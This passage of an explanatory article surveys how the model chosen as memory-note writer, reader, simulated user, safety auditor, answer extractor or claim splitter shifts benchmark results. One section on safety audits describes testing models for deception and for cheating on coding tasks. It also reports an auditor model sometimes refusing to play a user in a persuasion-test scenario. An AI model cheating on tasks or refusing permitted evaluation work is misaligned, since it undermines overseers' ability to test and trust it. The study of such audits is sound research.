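Qwen wrote no notes, so its column must be excluded. In the remaining nine cells, the three matched pairs (in bold) average 92.08 and the six mismatched pairs average 92.65. The same-model advantage is −0.57 points, or about nine questions out of 1,540. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better with its own notes than with the others', while Gemini and DeepSeek did worst with their own.

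A difference of 0.57 points may well be chance. Each cell is a single run, and all the questions come from ten conversations. When the researchers compared versions of SoMem on the same questions, the 95% intervals extended roughly one to three points either side of the measured difference. The table can't rule out a small advantage, but an advantage of 13.7 points would very likely show up in it.

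Huang and colleagues ran a larger grid on the same questions, with five writers and five readers ranging from GPT-4.1-mini to Claude Opus 5.5. With the full version of ContextFact, matched pairs, in which the same model writes and reads, average 88.96, and mismatched pairs average 88.94. For every model, the score with its own notes is within 0.3 points of the value expected from its general strength as a writer and as a reader. With the simpler version, matched pairs have an average advantage of about 0.3 points.

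Accuracy depended far more on which model read the notes than on which model wrote them. Switching readers while keeping the same notes changed accuracy by 6.8 to 8.1 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.9 points for switching writers while keeping the same reader. Opus 5.5 scored 93.57% with notes by Qwen3.5-27B and 93.96% with its own, so a team could save money by having the cheaper model write the notes.

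Studies with fewer pairings are harder to interpret. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), Claude corrected speech transcripts using written advice accumulated from earlier mistakes. Its word error rate on one dataset fell from 6.68% to 6.08% with advice written by a MiniMax model, and to 3.94% with its own. The larger drop may come from using the same model to write and read the advice, or Claude may simply write better advice. In *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), by contrast, a small model with 8 billion parameters scored about 1.3 points higher on each of two tests with other models' notes than with its own. The larger models in that study did about as well or slightly worse with other models' notes. A model that writes poor notes has the most to gain from another model's, and only testing every writer with every reader can separate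 this effect from compatibility between particular models.

### Why the results differ

Yang and colleagues used F1 and the LoCoMo tests used a judge, but this difference in scoring does not explain the difference in results. Huang and colleagues also published F1 scores for all 25 pairs, and the same-model advantage in those scores is −0.2 points.

SoMem may have found no same-model advantage partly because its readers could open the original messages. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points when the researchers blocked that access, so readers evidently use the messages to fill gaps in the notes. But ContextFact's readers see only the notes, and they show no same-model advantage either.

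The form of the notes is a better explanation. ContextFact has the writer put each fact in one note with the context needed to understand it, and its program resolves the dates in advance. SoMem checks the structure and links of every update before accepting it. The raw notes in the Rosetta Memory grid had almost no rules except that they could not give the answer, and the advantage disappeared after the rewriters tidied them up.

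The subject of the questions may also contribute. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA ask about facts from Wikipedia, many of which models learn in training. A model writing notes might leave out a fact it already knows and then supply it when answering, while a different model reading the same notes could not. This can't happen with LoCoMo, whose questions are about details of particular people's conversations. None of these studies tests the idea directly.

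Another possibility is that strong readers cope with almost any notes, especially on a test where they already score above 90%. Huang and colleagues looked at questions that Qwen3.5-27B got wrong even though its notes contained the necessary clues. When asked whether a musician would enjoy performing at the Hollywood Bowl, Qwen replied that it had no information, although the notes mentioned his love of big stages and crowds. Opus 5.5 answered yes from the same notes, and it got all seven questions of this kind right. But reader strength can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1-mini score only about 86% to 87% on LoCoMo and don't consistently benefit from reading their own notes either.

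If rough notes are the main cause, a comparison of memory methods can be unfair even when every method uses the same models. When one model both writes and reads the notes, a method that stores raw notes gets the full same-model advantage, while a method that stores tidy, self-contained notes gets almost none. The tidy method's lead would then be larger if a different model read the notes.

### Do response models favour text they wrote themselves?

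A same-model advantage could also arise if response models rely more on their own writing than on other text. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested this by giving GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 a pair of conflicting passages for each question, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. Only one passage in each pair led to the right answer.

A model answered at most 22% of questions correctly when it had written the misleading passage itself, even though it had answered all of them correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone. Readers also favoured passages by other models. The preference was usually strongest for a reader's own text, but Llama 2 7B most favoured passages by the larger Llama 2 13B. Comparisons between pairs are approximate because each pair of writer and reader had its own set of questions.

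Much of the preference seems to arise because the model-written passages resembled the questions more closely and were complete. The Wikipedia passages were extracts of about 100 words that could break off in the middle of an explanation.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, removed most of these differences by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B reword human passages without changing the facts. The models then answered questions from pairs of passages. They showed no overall preference for their own text, and factual correctness strongly affected which passage they chose.

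The same study asked the models to rate each passage from 1 to 5 for its usefulness in answering a question. On one dataset, Llama 2 rated its own versions 0.56 points above the human originals, but it also rated GPT-3.5's versions 0.44 points above them, so most of its preference was not specific to its own versions. GPT-3.5 rated both models' versions less than 0.1 points above the originals. Averaged across the two models, ratings were only about 0.05 points higher when a model rated its own versions than when it rated the other's.

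*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds the same pattern as the two earlier studies, though its data are on five models choosing between human-written and model-written texts, not answering questions from them. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while a person chose them 36% of the time. Models favored their own text by a further 1.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 120 possible ways of reassigning the models' names gave a result at least as large.

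A general preference for model-written text causes a different problem for benchmarks. If a memory method supplies model-written notes and the baseline supplies extracts from a human conversation, every reader model may make better use of the notes because of how they are written. The method's gain would then look consistent across reader models, even though part of it came from style.

### Notes trained for one reader

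Some memory methods train the writer with feedback from one reader, so the notes could work well only for that reader. Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026) tested whether such notes help other readers in *Learning What to Remember*. Their writer, based on Qwen3-8B, reads a scientific paper in 1,024-token chunks and rewrites a note of at most 256 tokens after each chunk. A fixed reader, Qwen3-14B, uses the note and the current chunk to extract the methods, tasks, datasets and metrics the paper discusses.

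Training rewards each rewrite for what it adds to the note. If F(t, j) is the reader's score on chunk j with version t of the note, and the paper has N chunks, the reward for rewrite t is

the sum, from j = t to N, of F(t, j) − F(t−1, j)

The reader therefore tries both the old and the new note on the current chunk and every later one. A rewrite gets credit for adding a detail that becomes useful ten chunks later, but not for information already in the old note.

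After training, the researchers gave the notes to six readers from four model families. The scores are F1 for grouping mentions of the same item:

| Reader | Without notes | With notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 40.0 | 51.3 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 | 44.5 | 10.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 38.3 | 46.6 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 | 41.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 50.7 | 5.5 |
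| Mistral Nemo 12B | 39.3 | 42.0 | 2.7 |

Every reader improved, so the writer had not learned to write notes that only its training reader could use. But the training reader gained the most, and testing it alone would have shown a gain four times as large as testing only Mistral Nemo. Fit to the training reader may not be the only reason the gains differed, since Qwen3-32B started with a higher score than Phi and Llama and also gained less.

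The gains in the table are relative to having no notes. Qwen3-14B scored 37.8 with notes from the untrained writer, which is lower than its score without notes, so its gain comes from training the writer. For the other five readers, the published figures don't separate the effect of training from the effect of having any notes.

Tang and colleagues also trained one 8-billion-parameter model to both write notes and read them. It scored 44.7 without notes and 44.9 with them. Joint training made it a much better reader than the ordinary Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B scored almost as high, 44.5, when it used notes from the separately trained writer. Any habits the jointly trained model shared between writing and reading therefore brought no visible benefit.

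### How a change of model compares with a method's lead

Even without a same-model advantage, the models can affect the score more than the memory method under test does. In the main comparison on LongMemEval-S, a version of the *LongMemEval* benchmark, GPT-6 Luna wrote the notes and answered the questions for every method quoted here. SoMem scored 76.5%, 2 points above the best baseline, LightMem. Switching to DeepSeek V4 Flash in both roles raised SoMem's score by 13.7 points, to 90.2%.

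*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* reports no baseline with DeepSeek V4 Flash on LongMemEval-S. The 90.2% therefore cannot show whether SoMem's 2-point lead would grow, shrink or vanish with the new models, and the paper rightly leaves it out of its ranking. The design is also coupled, since the writer and reader changed together. The ContextFact grid suggests that the reader probably caused most of the rise, but it used a different system and different questions.

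The baselines might well have risen too. Huang and colleagues tested several of the same baselines on the same 500 questions with Qwen3.5-27B, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both papers.

| Accuracy on LongMemEval-S (%) | With GPT-6 Luna | With Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no memory system | 65.8 | 83.2 |
| Nemori | 66.4 | 81.0 |
| LightMem | 74.5 | 78.4 |
| Mem0 | 72.8 | 76.8 |

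The baseline that gives the reader model the whole conversation scored 17.4 points higher with Qwen3.5-27B, moving from well below LightMem to well above it. The strongest baseline also differed between the two papers. The papers may differ in prompts and settings as well as models, so the change of model may not account for all of these differences.

On LoCoMo, the SoMem researchers reran some baselines on 100 of the questions with a replacement reader, GPT-5.6 Luna. SoMem scored 94%, E-mem 81% and LightMem 75%, while giving the reader the whole conversation scored 89%. SoMem's lead over E-mem was 13 points, compared with 2.7 in the main test with GPT-6 Luna. The new reader may have widened the lead, but so may the smaller set of questions and the researchers' own adaptations of E-mem and LightMem.

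ContextFact has better evidence that its gain holds across models, at least for one part of the system. The full version beat the simpler version in all 25 pairings of writer and reader models, by 0.06 to 2.6 points and by 1.1 on average. The comparison with outside baselines used only two models. ContextFact led Memora, the strongest baseline on LoCoMo, by 1.95 points when GPT-4.1-mini was both writer and reader, and by 2.2 when Qwen3.5-27B was.

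## Models that play the user

A simulated user writes its messages one at a time during the test, in reply to the response model, unlike a model that writes test questions or notes beforehand. Two systems can therefore have different conversations even with the same task and the same simulated user.

### A customer with private instructions

*τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark of this kind, tests models as customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, another model plays the customer from a set of private instructions. The agent has the company's policies and tools to look up and change records in its database, but it has to find out from the customer what they want.

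When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The agent earns a reward of 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward is the share of tasks it completes. The scoring uses no judge model, but the simulated user still affects the score because it controls what the agent learns and when.

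In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The instructions add that if there is no full-size, backlit, clicky keyboard, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat. Suppose the shop has no such keyboard. If the simulated user mentions this preference in its first message, the agent can skip a round of questions. If it waits, the agent must report the problem and ask what to do. If it forgets the preference and accepts a keyboard without a backlight, the agent fails the task despite doing what the simulated user asked, because the database ends up in the wrong state.

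### One agent, several user models

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran the retail tasks with four models as the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviations over three runs were between 1.2 and 3.5 points, so the gap of nearly 9 points between the two Claude models is probably real, while the three lower scores are hard to tell apart. Sonnet 4.5 may play the customer better or may have seen the tasks in training. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report results under several user models.

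Their experiment used only one agent, so it can't show whether the choice of customer changes which agent scores highest. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the training of an open model of that name, tested four agents on τ²-bench with three models as the customer. τ²-bench is a successor to τ-bench in which the customer can sometimes use tools too. One agent, GLM-4.5-Air, completed 57.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Every agent scored highest with Sonnet 5 as the customer in every domain.

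The rankings moved less than the scores. In telecoms, the four agents ranked in the same order with all three customers. In retail, an early version of Rufus-Air always came first, but its lead was only 0.2 points with Sonnet 5 as the customer. The final version has results only with Sonnet 5, so a reader who compares them with another paper's scores needs to check that both used the same customer.

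Evaluators can also repeat a test of a method with several user models. *MIMESIS* (2026) introduces a 9-billion-parameter model that plays the user while an agent trains. Agents trained with it scored higher on average than agents trained with GPT-5.5, whichever of nine other models played the user in the final test. One of the nine, Claude Opus 5, sometimes refused to play the user in a persuasion task, which affected its results on that task.

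An agent might adapt to the user it practised with, so the choice of user for the final test matters. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained one small agent with gpt-oss-20b as the customer and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b, then tested both agents with both customers. After four rounds of training, the agent trained with the 20b customer did 3.9 points better with that customer, and the other agent did 8.8 points better with the 120b customer. The same-model advantage is the average of the two, about 6 points. But the standard deviations between test rounds ran from 2.9 to 9.5 points and there was only one training run per agent, so the paper does not treat the advantage as stable.

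### Simulated customers and human ones

Seshadri and colleagues also had people play the customer, again with GPT-4o as the agent. They first ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o in both roles, then picked three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%. The agent's success rate on these 18 tasks was therefore 50% by design with the simulated customer, compared with 45.2% with participants from the United States.

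The small difference in the averages conceals larger ones in both directions. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0% with people. To keep such gaps from cancelling, the researchers used a calibration error:

calibration error = the sum over difficulty levels of (share of human conversations at that level) × |success with people − success with the simulated user|

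The result was 15.1 points, part of which may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than a 0% success rate implies. The shortfall at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, since the agent's average over all the retail tasks was about 68%.

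The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly its rate with the simulated customer, but only 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two groups remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

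The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore learn little about how an agent handles people who misread their instructions or carry out only part of them.

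### Checking whether the user follows its instructions

A τ-bench reward tells an evaluator nothing directly about whether the simulated user did its job. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured this separately. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from τ²-bench, covering telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. Each task has a list of criteria for the customer's behaviour, 5.7 on average, drawn from its private instructions and the general rules for simulated users. The fidelity score is

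fidelity = conversations in which the user met every criterion ÷ conversations scored

This is a strict standard. A user model with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would score only about 0.75.

| Model playing the customer | GPT-5.5's mean reward | Customer's fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 |
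| Gemma 31B | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Gemma 26B | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 |

The same agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which of seven models played the customer. GPT-5.4-mini accounts for half of that range, and each model played each task only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Reward is also a poor measure of how faithfully a model follows its instructions as the customer. The agent did better with Qwen3.6-35B, which often broke its instructions, than with Gemma 31B, which was much more faithful. Across all seven models, the customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

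The most common fault was giving information too early. Every model was instructed to wait until the agent asked, but in one telecoms task Qwen3.6-35B gave its name and phone number in its opening message. The agent then had less to find out but still had to make the same database changes. Since the program checks only the result, the reward can stay the same even though the task is easier.

Early disclosure lowered the agent's success rate by 4.3 points on average, though the rate was higher with early disclosure in more than half of the combinations of user model and domain. Success fell by 51.5 points when the customer strayed from its goal, for example by giving up too soon. In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer disclosed information early. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, if early disclosure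 is more common in tasks that need fewer steps.

The fidelity scores also depend on language models. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria and later graded the conversations, without being told which model had played the customer. It could make the same mistake in both steps, but GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria before the grading, which reduces this risk. Jain and Sandhu did not include Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 among the seven customer models because their outputs had been used to make the criteria. They did include Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Claude model like the grader.

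In telecoms, a program could check some of the grading by comparing the customer's actions on its phone with the required actions. It found 54 conversations with a missing action, and Opus 4.8 had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of them. Counting these misses would lower the models' telecoms scores by up to 0.07 but would not change their order.

### Following a script and resembling a person

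A simulated user can score high on fidelity without behaving like a person. A perfectly faithful one would never misread its instructions, while the human customers in *Lost in Simulation* often did. An evaluator testing whether an agent can gather information step by step needs a user that follows its instructions, but predicting how the agent will do with customers also requires the user to make the mistakes that customers make.

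Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured resemblance to people. They had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulated users. Their index averages six scores out of 100, covering writing style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate and the ratings users gave afterwards. The first four compare how often people and models do particular things:

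similarity = 100 × 2 × the smaller rate ÷ the sum of the two rates

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a similarity of about 48. On the full index, the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. A human user typed just a name and ZIP code, got an authentication error and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't have the order number and finished in three turns. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

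The human figures also have limits. The participants were playing a role rather than pursuing their own needs, and the researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which people played it badly. One researcher checked 51 conversations and would have kept 6 of the 15 that GPT-5 had rejected. The filter may therefore have removed some ordinary human carelessness, making people look more like the simulated users than they are.

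Making a simulated user more lifelike is difficult. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share of messages with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models trained to imitate people or play users did no better than the best general-purpose models, and one of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

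A simulated user can also reproduce the agent's success rate without closely resembling people in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored higher, at 73.5, but had an error of 17.2 points. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the study's human conversations and also found that methods for simulating users rank differently on how closely they resemble people than on how well they reproduce the agent's results.

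When simulated users help choose between agents, the order in which they rank the agents matters most. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compared six simulated users with 351 real sessions, and checked their rankings of nine agents against a ranking based on real users' satisfaction. A simulated user based on Claude Sonnet 5 had the best overall score, but its ranking matched the real one less closely (Kendall's τ = 0.44) than that of another simulated user, SimulatorArena (0.67). If there were no ties, the Claude-based one put 10 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order and SimulatorArena put 6. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

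### Audits of behaviour

Safety researchers use simulated users to look for harmful behaviour, such as deceiving users or cheating on a task. A model called the auditor plays the user, and often the tools as well, and tries to draw out the behaviour from the model under test. A judge then scores the transcript. The auditor usually has no fixed script, so it has more influence than the simulated customer in τ-bench.

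Petri is an open-source audit tool from Anthropic, which has used it to assess each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results in *Petri 2.0* (2026) come from a crossed design in which two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran 181 scenarios on every model under test, and three judges scored all the transcripts. The published charts average over the auditors, so a score of 0.3 could mean 0.3 with both auditors, or 0 with one and 0.6 with the other.

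Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The main results in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) cover 16 models and four behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, ran the audits and judged the transcripts for all of them. A separate experiment tested whether the audits could tell ordinary models from versions given an odd trait through hidden instructions, and varied only the model that ran the audits. For a trait called "increasing pep", the two versions' scores differed by only about 1 point out of 10 with GPT-5 as the auditor, compared with about 6 with the other auditors. An evaluator who used GPT-5 alone could easily have missed the trait.

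The choice of model doesn't always matter much. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) tested a method for getting a small Qwen model to encourage self-harm, using all four combinations of Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scenario writer and judge. The behaviour appeared in 89.6% to 99.5% of the transcripts in every combination, but rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences.

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for each auditor. The study used Petri with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors to test Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a scale from 1 to 10 for cheating on impossible coding tasks, the two tested models averaged 4.8 and 3.9 when Grok was the auditor, but both scored near the bottom when GPT-5.6 was.

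The choice of auditor also affected what the researchers could conclude about a method. Giving Grok a real codebase to use when inventing its scenarios lowered the cheating scores to 1.3 and 1.8, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.6 as auditor, because those scores were already close to the minimum. Giving the auditor transcripts of the tested model's earlier behaviour raised the cheating scores in all four pairings, although a later experiment traced most of that effect to a short description of the benchmark that came with the transcripts.

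Petri, which the non-profit Meridian Labs now develops, lets users set the auditor, the model under test and the judge separately, so they can swap the auditor with one change to a command. But the new auditor may refuse the work. Many of GPT-5.6's audits for compliance with harmful requests failed because its provider flagged them as a possible cybersecurity risk, so Slater and colleagues had to base that part of their analysis on Grok alone.

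## Models and programs that extract answers, claims and facts

An extractor determines which parts of an existing text count toward the score, but it cannot improve the text.

### Two extractors, one set of replies

Many developers train models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If the trained model also beats its base model on tests in other subjects, developers take this as a sign of wider benefits. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of that improvement comes from the program that extracts the answers.

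ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, includes a question about a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model ends with `\boxed{B}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer. Both are right, but an extractor that searches only for the box marks the first reply wrong. Over 500 questions, this extractor measures a 30.6-percentage-point gain in accuracy from training. An extractor that accepts an answer either in the box or in the text measures a gain of 9.8 points on the same replies.

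Lyu calls the difference the format gain:

reported gain = accuracy of the trained model − accuracy of the base model, both read by the benchmark's extractor

fixed gain = the same difference, with both models read by one extractor that accepts either form

format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

format share = format gain ÷ reported gain

In this example, the format gain is 20.8 points and the format share is 68%. The reported gain uses the same extractor for both the base model and the trained model, as a method gain should, but the extractor's errors don't cancel because it misses far more of the base model's answers than of the trained model's.

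Lyu repeated the measurement on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro for four pairs of base and trained models with about 7 billion parameters each. The main result covers 46 comparisons, all with a clearly positive reported gain. Each comparison combines one model pair, one test, one prompt and one extractor copied from public code. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, and the average fixed gain was 4.0. Format gains made up 82% of the total reported gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. Adding the other readable comparisons with a non-zero gain lowers this pooled share to 75%.

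The trained models had mainly learned where to put the answer. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, 67% of the trained models' replies contained a box, compared with 30% of the base models'. Asking for a box in the prompt lowered the format share only a little, from 86% to 79%.

The effect nearly vanished for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with another recipe, DAPO. The format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99% of its replies, compared with 42% for the smaller base models, so an extractor that reads only the box missed very little. When the prompt didn't ask for a box, one box-only extractor found answers in at most 3% of the base model's replies and 12% to 19% of the trained model's, so it was partly luck that the gain measured with it was about the same size as the fixed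 gain. A single pair can't show whether the model's size, the training recipe or the base model explains the different result.

### No extractor is neutral

Other extractors give still other results for the 500 ARC-Challenge questions:

| Extractor | Where it looks for the answer | Gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | A line of the form "Answer: X" | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
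| Lyu's fixed extractor | The box, or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero | Only the box | +30.6 |

Even the 9.8-point gain is too high, because the fixed extractor counts a reply as wrong when it finds no answer in it. This happened in 56 of the base model's 500 replies, compared with 7 of the trained model's. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct answer in 43 of those 56, mostly because the base model had written out the whole option on a line of its own. Counting those 43 replies as correct raises the base model's score by 8.6 points, which is nearly the entire gain.

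Across all 112 combinations of model pair, test and prompt, the highest and lowest gains that different extractors produced from the same replies differed by a median of 15 points. One cause is the handling of replies with no boxed answer. Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor returns the whole reply, and Lyu's scoring then compares its first character with the answer key, so a reply that opens with the word "Answer" is scored as choosing option A. On the three out-of-domain tests, this rule marked about 7% of the base models' replies correct and about 5% of the trained models'.

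Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some extractors to tests that the extractors' own code does not cover, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published result. But the same thing could happen in published results. Lyu found 17 multiple-choice results of this kind in 18 recent model releases, and at least 13 of them came from extracting the answer from generated text. One release avoided the problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each option, which requires no extractor.

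### Language models as answer extractors

A language model can interpret a reply that matches none of a program's patterns. To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each read the same 2,720 replies and report which option each reply gave. The two models agreed on 98.2% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 settled the rest. Based on these readings, the format share was 77% (interval 70% to 85%). The sample is too small to tell whether this really differs from 82%.

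When the fixed extractor found an answer, the language-model extractors matched it 98.6% of the time. Most of the differences were in replies where the fixed extractor found no answer. The language-model extractors found a correct answer in 52% of these replies from trained models and 39% of those from base models, so the fixed extractor had lowered the trained models' scores slightly more.

A language model used to extract answers may solve the question itself and report the right option when the reply was vague or wrong, which pattern-matching can't do. This error raises scores more for models that write vaguer replies. Lyu told the three extractor models not to solve the question, and didn't show them the answer key or the name of the model that wrote the reply. But all three were Claude models, so they may share some mistakes, and no person has checked their readings. Lyu also cites Molfese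 and colleagues' *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), which found that rule-based extraction often underestimates models and that language models make systematic errors of their own when they extract answers.

### Splitting a text into claims

A biography has no single final answer to extract, so tests of factual accuracy break it into claims. The best-known method is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It first divides the text into sentences. A language model, the splitter, then turns each sentence into a list of short claims, and another model checks each claim against a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The score for a text is

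FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

The score is supposed to measure the model that wrote the text, but it also depends on which claims the splitter extracts. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." If the splitter leaves out "French" and "food critic", two errors go unnoticed and the writing model's score rises. If the splitter adds that Babbage was a dancer, the claim fails the check and the score falls because of something the model never wrote.

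A splitter can also change the score without making any mistake. In this invented example, four splitters work on the same text:

| Invented example | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitter A | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Splitter B cuts each true claim in two | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| Splitter C cuts each false claim in two | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Splitter D cuts every claim in two | 16 | 4 | 80% |

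Splitter B might turn "She was born in Paris in 1950" into one claim about the place and another about the year. The text is no more accurate, but its two errors are now a smaller share of its claims. Finer splitting changes the score only when it increases the numbers of true and false claims by different proportions, which is why splitter D gives the same score as splitter A.

Overlapping claims distort the score in a similar way. Some splitters turned a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into a series of claims, each repeating the previous one and adding a detail. If the first claim is false, the later ones are false too, so one error lowers the score several times.

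### What happened when only the splitter changed

Wanner and colleagues measured these effects on 500 biographies from each of 12 models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and several small open models from 2023. They kept the biographies and the fact-checking model fixed and compared seven ways of splitting the text. Of the four shown in the table, the first three are prompts for the same GPT-3.5 model. The fourth uses PredPatt, a program that splits sentences by their grammar, and GPT-3.5 then turns the fragments into full sentences.

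| Splitter | Claims per biography | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 46.9% | 35.3% |
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 54.8% | 51.4% | 42.8% | 33.0% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 51.1% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 35.6% | 36.8% | 36.5% | 24.1% |

The average score depended little on the number of claims. Wanner and colleagues' prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt, but the average was 33.0% with both. The ranking of the 12 models was also fairly stable. With every splitter except PredPatt, GPT-4 came first and only neighbouring models changed places.

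PredPatt ranked GPT-4 third, probably because it made more mistakes when extracting claims from GPT-4's text. Only 83% of the claims it took from GPT-4's biographies followed from the original sentences, compared with 94% for Alpaca 65B, whose biographies yielded about a quarter as many claims. One of its claims about Nash was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." Long, complicated sentences give a weak splitter more chances to make mistakes, and those mistakes lower the score of the model that wrote the sentences.

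As a remedy, Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every claim against the sentence it came from and discarding those that the sentence does not support. This filter raised PredPatt's average to 27.6% and moved GPT-4 up to second. It did not bring the other six splitters closer together, as their averages ranged from 33.0% to 35.3% before the filter and from 35.6% to 38.0% after it. The filter removes unsupported claims but does not change how finely the splitter divides the rest.

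Wanner and colleagues also propose scoring splitters by the average number of claims per text that pass this filter. Their own prompt scored highest, at 42.3, and the WiCE prompt lowest, at 20.0. Splitters that cover the whole text in small claims score higher, but repeated claims could also raise the score.

All these figures compare splitting methods. The study also has some evidence on the splitter model, because Wanner and colleagues used a cheaper model in place of Min and colleagues' older one. Min and colleagues reported scores of 60.4% for ChatGPT and 59.9% for GPT-4. With the cheaper splitter and the same prompt, the scores were 52.2% and 55.9%, which reversed the order of the top two models. Across all 12 models, the old and new scores still had a correlation of 0.98. The splitter may not be the only cause of these changes, since Wanner and colleagues also scored replies in which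 a model declined to write a biography, and the two studies may have treated these differently.

### Later work on claim splitting

*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a splitter can rewrite a false claim into true pieces, which gives an inaccurate text a high score. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), FActScore-style prompts often split claims too finely and weaken their qualifiers. In an invented example, "Some doctors suspect that the drug causes headaches" might become "The drug causes headaches", which is much harder to support.

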